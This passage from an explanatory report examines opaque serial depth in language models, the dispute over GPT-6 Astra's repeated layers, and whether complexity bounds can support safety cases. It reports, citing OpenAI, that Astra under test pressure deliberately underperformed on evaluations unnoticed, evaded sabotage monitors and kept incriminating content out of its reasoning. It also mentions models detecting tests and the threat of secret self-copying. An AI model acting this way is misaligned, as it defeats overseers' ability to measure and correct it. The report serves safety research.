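The highest figure is based on 48 rounds, the maximum. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the depth about a third as large.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the vectors are readable. Each vector is a blend of token vectors, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. When they removed every token with a probability below 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The remaining tokens were mostly guesses at the final text. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of them matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one.

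Some of the reasoning still disappears from the final text. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to compute the following numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold".

On a set of monitoring tests, readers could extract about as much information from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma writes long answers as a sequence of blocks, and each block is ordinary text by the time the next one begins.

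### Redwood Research's definition of readable

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, look for a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. The paper comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published an earlier version in September 2026. It counts a point in the computation as readable if it meets three conditions:

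- The model first learned to produce its output at that point by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Practically every possible output got its meaning from that training. This excludes vectors, blends of tokens and newly invented tokens.
- Nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, for instance as a code for its own internal vectors.

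Training also must not pass gradients back through the tokens as if they were continuous numbers, because that would shape the tokens to suit later layers instead of readers.

Ordinary further training doesn't change the classification, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible. A chain still counts as readable if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, but not if it consists of new tokens invented for the model, though a person might understand neither. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know before training how legible the chain will be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave more to judgement, and suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. They also warn that much heavier reinforcement learning could make chains of thought less readable.

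The two papers also count operations differently. In Redwood's version, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. This fixed number replaces the limit "polynomial in the number of weights", which is hard to apply to a single model because it only has a clear meaning for a family of networks of growing size.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and a context of *S* tokens, the depth is roughly

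$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17).$$

Most of this depth comes from long sums. In each layer, four matrix multiplications lie on the longest path: one that computes queries, keys and values, one that processes the result of attention, and two in the feed-forward network. Each adds up about *d* numbers (the last one 4*d*), which accounts for the four logarithms. Attention also adds up *S* terms. The 17 covers shorter sums and single operations.

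A model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has log₂ *d* = 13 and log₂ *S* = 17, so its depth is about

$$80 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 80 \times 86 = 6{,}880.$$

Doubling the context would add only 80 to the figure of 6,880. Running all the layers twice for each token would double it to 13,760, and 100 steps of latent reasoning would raise it to 688,000.

For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490. Their figure is lower because they let one gate combine several simple operations, and they run some parts in parallel that DeepMind's calculation put in sequence.

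By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights active for each token. If that trend continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth would rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. A switch to latent reasoning could increase depth by a factor of hundreds in one step.

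The count can also overstate how much unwritten reasoning a model can do. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated normalisation step adds 200 to the depth of each of the 61 layers, or 12,200 in total. Each repetition handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that developers explain such cases individually.

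Whether DiffusionGemma counts as a deep model depends on the definition. Redwood's rule counts it as one because its vectors didn't get their meaning from human text. Engels and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the same vectors are largely readable. Sheffield and colleagues know of that work but doubt that such methods will keep working as models grow.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

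About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, The Information reported that the model repeats some of its layers before producing each token. As Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the method and taking it further.

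A model with repeated layers can still write a chain of thought, as Raschka explains, so Kahn is mistaken in writing that it puts only its final answer into words. Because the repetition only adds computation before each token, opaque depth grows in proportion to the number of repetitions. The exception is a variant in which layers at different depths share their stored keys and values. Early repetitions at one token can then use results from late repetitions at the previous token without those results passing through text, so opaque depth grows with the length of the answer.

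OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

His statement neither confirms nor denies that Astra repeats layers. Kahn treats the repetition as a fact and reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited how much they used it. Raschka thinks repetition is very likely, but points out that OpenAI could instead have used twice as many ordinary layers.

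Even if Astra is only twice as deep as GPT-4, it might be two or three times as deep as the model it replaced. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does acknowledge that Astra is harder to monitor. It reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety and security rules overall than its predecessor.

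Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this decline comes from the architecture. Raschka suspects that the chains are less informative mainly because they are shorter, since more capable models make fewer mistakes and need less text. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's "across most output token lengths". If so, shorter chains can't fully explain the decline. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed significantly, though they call the cause unclear.

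### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can run DeepMind's program or work through Redwood's formula for a model with published code. Astra's weights and code are secret, and the section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't describe the architecture. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's architecture either, so outsiders can't check either number in the ratio Pachocki gave.

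It also leaves unclear what he counted. DeepMind's and Redwood's figures for Gemma 3 1B differ by a factor of 2.3, which is more than the factor he gave. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a commentary from September 2026, cites an estimate by the researcher Fabien Roger that one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations. Redwood's formula gives about 8,000, or 20 times as many, for GPT-3's 96 layers, width of 12,288 and context of 2,048 tokens. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers of secret models report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculating both by the same method.

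Even a verified figure for Astra's depth might apply only to its current number of repetitions. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, asked whether OpenAI could later make Astra much deeper just by raising that number, perhaps with a little fine-tuning. Some published designs allow this. Raschka describes a 2025 model with 3.5 billion weights whose users can choose to repeat its middle layers 8, 32 or 64 times. Its score on a test of everyday reasoning levelled off after about eight repetitions, but its results in school mathematics and programming kept improving with more.

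Greenblatt also asked whether Astra's abilities within a single pass had jumped above the trend, which outsiders can investigate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that in tests without written steps, Astra was nearly perfect on ten benchmarks and GPT-5.5 on only four, but either better training or greater depth could explain the difference.

### Does low depth keep reasoning in the open?

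Researchers almost never know how much depth a task requires, so they can rarely use an upper bound on a model's depth to show that it must write down its reasoning to do the task. Nobody has proved that any problem in P needs a depth that grows faster than the logarithm of the input length. Such a proof would separate NC1 from P, which is an open problem. For 131,072 tokens the base-2 logarithm is 17, so a problem that needed 100 times the logarithm would need a depth of 1,700, well within a depth of 6,880.

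Under standard conjectures, some problems need more than logarithmic depth as they grow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention one that looks relevant to safety: planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. The conjectures don't establish how large the problem must be before a depth of 6,880 is too little.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, put the question to experts in circuit complexity. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, they agree so far that a depth bound has to be very low to be of much use, and Irving considers a depth in the hundreds a "fake bound". The commentary interprets this as hundreds of layers, because a single pass of existing models already takes more than a hundred serial operations.

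Small differences in depth may also matter. The same commentary cites experiments with open models in which those with about 1.3 times as many layers had twice the time horizon when working without written steps. If that relation held for larger models, doubling the depth would make the horizon roughly six times as long. According to the commentary, other differences between the models may have distorted this estimate, and repeating layers would probably help less than adding new ones.

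The argument also doesn't cover harmful acts that take little thought. Sheffield and colleagues accept that a model can do some of these without much hidden reasoning. They are mainly concerned with tasks such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of a model, which they expect to require a long process of planning and revision.

Even when a task forces a model to write, the text may be a poor record of its reasoning. A token shows an intermediate result, not necessarily how the model got it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its guess, but not why. An ordinary chain of thought is usually more informative because it imitates the way people explain themselves, but the depth calculation doesn't measure this. Text can also carry content that readers don't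 notice. OpenAI has seen no evidence of this in Astra, but the commentary *GPT-6 Astra* calls OpenAI's claims on this point unjustified.

Researchers can test part of this by paraphrasing a model's reasoning. If the model relies only on what its words mean to people, the paraphrase should be no less useful than the original. Sheffield and colleagues describe an experiment that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a base model trained on paraphrased reasoning did about as well as one trained on the original. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests in which models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when they could do the task well only by writing out their reasoning. These results support the argument where it applies, but only for the models and tasks tested.

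Depth also doesn't capture how much computation happens in parallel. A thousand agents exchanging vectors instead of text might have no more combined depth than a single agent reasoning in vectors for the same length of time, but they would do far more computation outside readable text. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest a second measure, the largest amount of computation that any group of models does without passing through readable text.

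## Which claims about a model's abilities can a bound support?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and AI researchers have since started using them.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four arguments that AI developers could make for a system's safety. The simplest, inability, is that the system is acceptable because it could not cause a given harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Developers could also argue that safeguards would stop the system, that it would not cause the harm even though it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

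A proof that no choice of weights lets a model solve a problem can be strong evidence that the model is unable to cause a particular harm, depending on how the problem relates to that harm.

### The structure of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six claims:

1. A red team, which plays the role of the attacker, has listed ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm.
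2. The team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing, even if it learns or someone modifies it while it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as the users and the system.

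An impossibility result could replace the evidence from fine-tuning, and it would also cover later changes to the weights. But it can't show that the red team has thought of every harmful plan, or that a system that fails the proxy task will also fail to cause the harm.

This last gap has appeared in practice. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case's argument that a model couldn't do harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked stealth and awareness of its situation. The argument did not prove that every route to the harm requires both. Other parts of the safety case made up for this with a separate analysis of each route and additional safeguards.

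Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely less on arguments from inability as systems become more powerful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) likewise predicts that future systems will probably be too capable for such arguments to work.

### What developers rely on today

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) contains several judgements of this kind. It concludes that the model can help make known chemical and biological weapons but falls short of CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel ones. The card's reasons are that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, across the company's evaluations, and still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The card also states that the model is far from being able to replace Anthropic's researchers, citing internal measurements and external tests.

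These conclusions come from tests and can be uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) says the company holds its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on difficult biological and chemical projects. No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below the threshold but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have put it above.

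Such tests are also becoming harder to run and interpret. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (discussed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) reports more signs than in GPT-6 Astra that the model detects when it is being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, its failures there are weaker evidence that it can't do the task.

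### Six conditions for using a theorem

A theorem can support a claim about a real system only if all of these conditions hold:

- **The task is formally defined.** It must have precise inputs and right answers. If the claim is about a harm, every route to the harm must require solving the task.
- **The architecture and precision match.** A bound for hard attention, for example, doesn't apply to a softmax model.
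- **The input is long enough.** The bound by Chen and colleagues, for example, applies only to inputs far longer than any context window.
- **Failure on worst cases is enough.** The theorem may guarantee only a single wrong answer among billions of right ones.
- **The claim states any conjecture it needs.** Most single-pass limits depend on TC0 and NC1 being different.
- **The bound covers the whole system in use.** That includes intermediate steps, tools and external memory.

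One claim concerns a warehouse that logs swaps among five containers. A transformer reads the log and answers with one token whether every container is back in its original place. The developer claims that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer with a fixed number of layers answers correctly for logs of every length. Another claim is that a commercial AI agent cannot plan an intrusion into a computer network.

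| Condition | Exact answers about the swap log | Planning an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Formally defined task | Yes, this is the cup problem | No |
| Matching architecture and precision | Yes, with log precision | Unknown if the design is secret |
| Long enough input | Yes, the claim covers every length | No, real networks have a limited size |
| Worst-case failure is enough | Yes, the claim is only about exactness | No, an attacker needs just one plan that works |
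| Conjecture stated | Yes | No theorem to which a conjecture could apply |
| Whole system covered | Yes, if the software allows only one token | No, the agent writes steps and runs programs |

The claim about the swap log still holds, but it is narrow. It gives no log length at which the model must make a mistake, and 80 layers can be enough for every log that fits in the context window. The claim also stops applying if the warehouse switches to a model that reasons before it answers. Some models can only be used with reasoning on. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that users of Claude Fable 5.2 cannot turn its reasoning off.

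The narrow claim is a reason for caution, because a system that answers correctly on short logs may still fail on long ones. A worst-case bound is good evidence that users shouldn't rely on a system to be right every time, but not that the system is harmless, since a system that fails on a few inputs can still do damage when it succeeds on the rest.

The intrusion claim fails even in a simplified form. Suppose each machine is a node, and a link means an attacker can get from one machine to another. Finding a route is then the reachability problem, which probably lies outside TC0. But a transformer of ordinary depth can solve it for a small network in a single pass, and an agent can write out a search or run a search program. Real intrusions also involve finding software flaws and stealing passwords, which this problem leaves out. The claim is also implausible for some current systems, since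 OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, according to the system card that thezvi quotes.

### "Hallucination Stations"

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) make the much broader claim that language models, and agents built on them, can't carry out tasks above a fairly low level of complexity. The paper has not been peer reviewed, according to Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

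For an input of *N* tokens with vectors of length *d*, attention takes about $N^2 d$ operations, regardless of the input's content. Sikka and Sikka argue that a model cannot correctly do a task that needs more operations than this. Their theorem is that a language model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt of *N* tokens contains a task of size *n* < *N* that takes *n*³ operations or more. They cite the time hierarchy theorem in the proof.

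Part of this is right. A single pass does a fixed amount of work for each input length, so it can't solve a problem that provably needs more. But $N^2 d$ is roughly the cost of reading the prompt and producing one token. If the model writes *t* tokens and stores its earlier keys and values, attention takes about

$$(N+t)^2 d$$

operations in total. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 100,000, that is about a million times as much work as $N^2 d$.

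Sikka and Sikka's first example is listing every string of *k* symbols from a set of *n*. There are $n^k$ such strings, and they conclude that a model can't list them once this number exceeds the number of operations needed to read the prompt. But the model runs more passes for each string it writes, and it can work out each string from the one before. With two symbols and *k* = 13, the list has 8,192 strings and takes about 115,000 tokens, counting a separator after each string. That fits within the 128,000 tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 can output. The list for *k* = 14 doesn't fit, but this limit comes from the token cap. Sikka and Sikka also treat finding the number of strings as equally hard, although the answer is $n^k$.

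The second example is matrix multiplication, which takes about *n*³ operations by the schoolbook method. Two *n* × *n* matrices have 2*n*² entries, so the prompt has at least 2*n*² tokens. The paper's formula therefore allows at least $4n^4 d$ operations, which is more than enough. The paper restricts the claim to matrices whose dimensions exceed the size of the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the two matrices would have more than 20 billion entries, far more than any current context window can hold. Faster methods also exist, so *n*³ is not a lower bound on the number of operations needed.

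Sikka and Sikka then argue that agents can't reliably check each other's work, since checking such a task would generally take as long as doing it. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. You can test whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B* by choosing a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes about 3*n*² multiplications for *n* × *n* matrices. A wrong *C* passes with probability at most one half, so the chance that it passes 20 independent tests is less than one in a million.

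Some checks are harder, such as the paper's example of verifying that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Checking every route would mean about $10^{17}$ comparisons, but a standard dynamic program needs only about 400 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. No known method is fast in every case for thousands of cities, but people and conventional software have the same difficulty.

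The paper gives two reasons to doubt that reasoning models escape the limit. The first is that the basic operation still takes the same amount of computation. This is true, but the model repeats the operation for every token, and transformers can solve every problem in P with polynomially many tokens. The second is that token budgets are too small for many tasks. They can be, depending on the budget and on which steps the model has to write itself.

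Sikka and Sikka cite the collapse in reasoning models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi as evidence. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* warns against inferring much about fundamental limits from that result, and notes that larger models have overcome many weaknesses that earlier critics identified.

The theorem mentions agents, but Sikka and Sikka concede that several language models working together can do more. An agent that calls one model many times gets some of the same benefit. The paper's definition of hallucination includes correct answers reached by a faulty method, so "unavoidably hallucinate" doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong.

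### What tools and memory change

If a model can write polynomially many steps, tools that run in polynomial time don't expand the set of problems it can solve in principle. The model and its tools together can still solve only problems in P, as long as the model makes polynomially many calls.

In practice, tools make a large difference. If a model writes a correct program instead of carrying out a long procedure itself, small errors no longer accumulate, and the program's steps don't count towards the token cap. The model only needs to know a method and express it as a program, which is often easier than carrying out every step.

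External memory removes another limit. A model that keeps all its notes in a context window of 256,000 tokens can store about half a megabyte, at 17 bits per token. If the model can save notes to a file and read them back later, the limit is the size of the disk.

The amount of information in a model's weights gives one of the few bounds that apply to real models without relying on a conjecture. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that a program with a short description can't reproduce arbitrarily complex functions. For example, 70 billion weights of 16 bits each take up 140 gigabytes, so almost certainly no setting of them can reproduce a 200-gigabyte file of random data without further input. A developer could use this to argue that the model hasn't memorised the file, but the bound doesn't rule out that an agent with access to a copy could reveal it.

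Anyone arguing that a system is unable to do something therefore has to state who controls it. If the weights are public, anyone can use a few lines of code to let the model write steps and call programs. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team probably won't find the best possible software to build around a model. They suggest either arguing that improvements in such software will be too small to matter, or monitoring for improvements and reassessing the system when they appear.

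### Limits shared by every computer

Some limits remain even with unlimited steps and tools. An undecidable problem is one that no computer program can solve for all inputs, such as whether a given program will ever stop. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that every language model gives infinitely many wrong answers to such a problem. A model can still correctly say whether most programs that people write will stop, or reply that it doesn't know.

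Cryptography gives more useful limits. Many systems use RSA, an encryption method that is secure only if factoring very large numbers is hard. An encryption method has to be hard to break for almost every randomly chosen key, whereas most problems in complexity theory are hard only in the worst case. If RSA meets this requirement, an AI agent with ordinary computers has practically no chance of recovering a well-chosen private key from the public one.

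A safety case could therefore include the claim that an agent can't decrypt a file by attacking the encryption itself, but not that the agent can't read the file. The agent might still steal the key, exploit a flaw in the software or persuade someone to open the file.

The assumption about factoring is also unproven. In December 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that US government agencies and a group of large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The reasons weren't yet clear, but a safety case that relied on an older method would need review.

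For most other hard problems, an approximate answer is often good enough. Finding the shortest route through many cities is hard in the worst case, but if a detour through a third city is never shorter than going direct, a fast method always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. An attacker also usually doesn't need the best plan.

### "The Deterministic Horizon"

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, proposes turning impossibility results into design rules. Each rule needs a boundary that designers can calculate in advance, a measurable penalty for crossing it, and advice on what to do instead.

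The main example is a depth beyond which a model's written reasoning supposedly becomes unreliable, however much training it has had. Guo estimates this horizon for a model with *L* layers and width *d* as

$$d^* \approx 2.74\,\ln L\,\sqrt{\ln d}.$$

For Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this gives a horizon of 27.4. Guo recommends ordinary chain of thought for tasks up to the horizon, redundant checks of each step for tasks up to twice the horizon, and handing the task to a tool beyond that.

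This number comes from the formula, which Guo fitted to measurements of 12 models on addition, checking proofs and navigating a grid, and not from the theorem in the thesis. The theorem gives an upper bound that grows in proportion to *L*, with an unspecified constant, whereas the formula grows with the logarithm of *L*. The thesis's printed predictions match the formula only for the four models with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. For GPT-2 Small, the formula gives 17.6, but the printed prediction is 19.5.

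The measurements also use different units from the theorem. Guo defines depth as the number of written steps times the number of layers, so a single step by a 32-layer model has a depth of 32, which already exceeds the model's horizon of 27. The experiments instead counted digits, proof steps and grid moves.

Part of the proof assumes that the results of all the steps must fit in the model's internal vectors. By this reasoning, 1,000 steps of the cup problem need about 7,000 bits. A model that writes down each arrangement needs only the next instruction and the latest arrangement, which takes about 7 bits.

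The strongest claim in Guo's thesis is that no training can move the horizon. For a two-layer model, the formula gives a horizon of about 7, even at a width of a million. But Amiri and colleagues trained two-layer models to find the parity of strings of up to 500 bits by writing out running parities. As evidence for the claim, Guo reports that fine-tuning one model on 5,000 worked solutions recovered only 3.2 percentage points of accuracy at twice the horizon. This result covers only one training method, so it doesn't establish that every other method would fail.

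Guo also calls tasks that need NC1 "provably impossible" in a single pass, but doesn't mention that this depends on TC0 and NC1 being different. For planning, the thesis reports a theoretical limit about 50 times what a model achieved in a simple block-stacking task, and it treats the theory as a qualitative guide.

Using a tool for long computations is sensible advice, and it is also sensible to ask that a limit come with a recommendation. But developers should measure at what length their own model needs a tool for their task, because the number of layers and the width don't determine it.

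### Choosing better tests

Theorems can also improve the tests behind arguments that a model cannot do something. Possibility results are particularly useful when a model fails, because they describe conditions under which the same kind of model could succeed.

| What the theory shows | What evaluators can do |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of layers may fail only on longer inputs | Increase the length until accuracy falls |
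| Written steps let a transformer solve any problem in P | Repeat failed tests with larger token budgets |
| Filler tokens allow more work in parallel | Add filler tokens to tests without written reasoning |
| Worked steps can make a problem learnable | Fine-tune on worked solutions as well as final answers |
| Programs can do steps outside the model | Let the model run code and save notes |

Clymer and colleagues regard failure after supervised fine-tuning as strong evidence that a model can't do a task, at least for strategies that the training data contains. Kim and Suzuki's small transformer couldn't learn to compute a hidden parity from final answers alone, but it did learn from worked steps with the right training method. A red team that trained it only on final answers would have wrongly reported that it couldn't compute the parity.

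Comparing the results can also help explain a failure. If accuracy falls as inputs get longer but recovers when the model is allowed to write out intermediate steps, the problem probably needs more sequential computation than the model can do in one pass. If filler tokens help instead, the model may have needed more parallel computation. If neither helps, the model may not have learned a suitable method, and more training could change the result.

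Complexity theory may support stronger guarantees about how well a model can be overseen than about what it can't do. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks when people or weaker AI systems can reliably supervise stronger ones. In one approach, debate, AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. Researchers try to prove that honest answers win under certain assumptions, or that a protocol can't guarantee this. They can choose the debate's rules so that such a proof is possible, but a claim that a model can't do something has to hold whatever method an attacker chooses.
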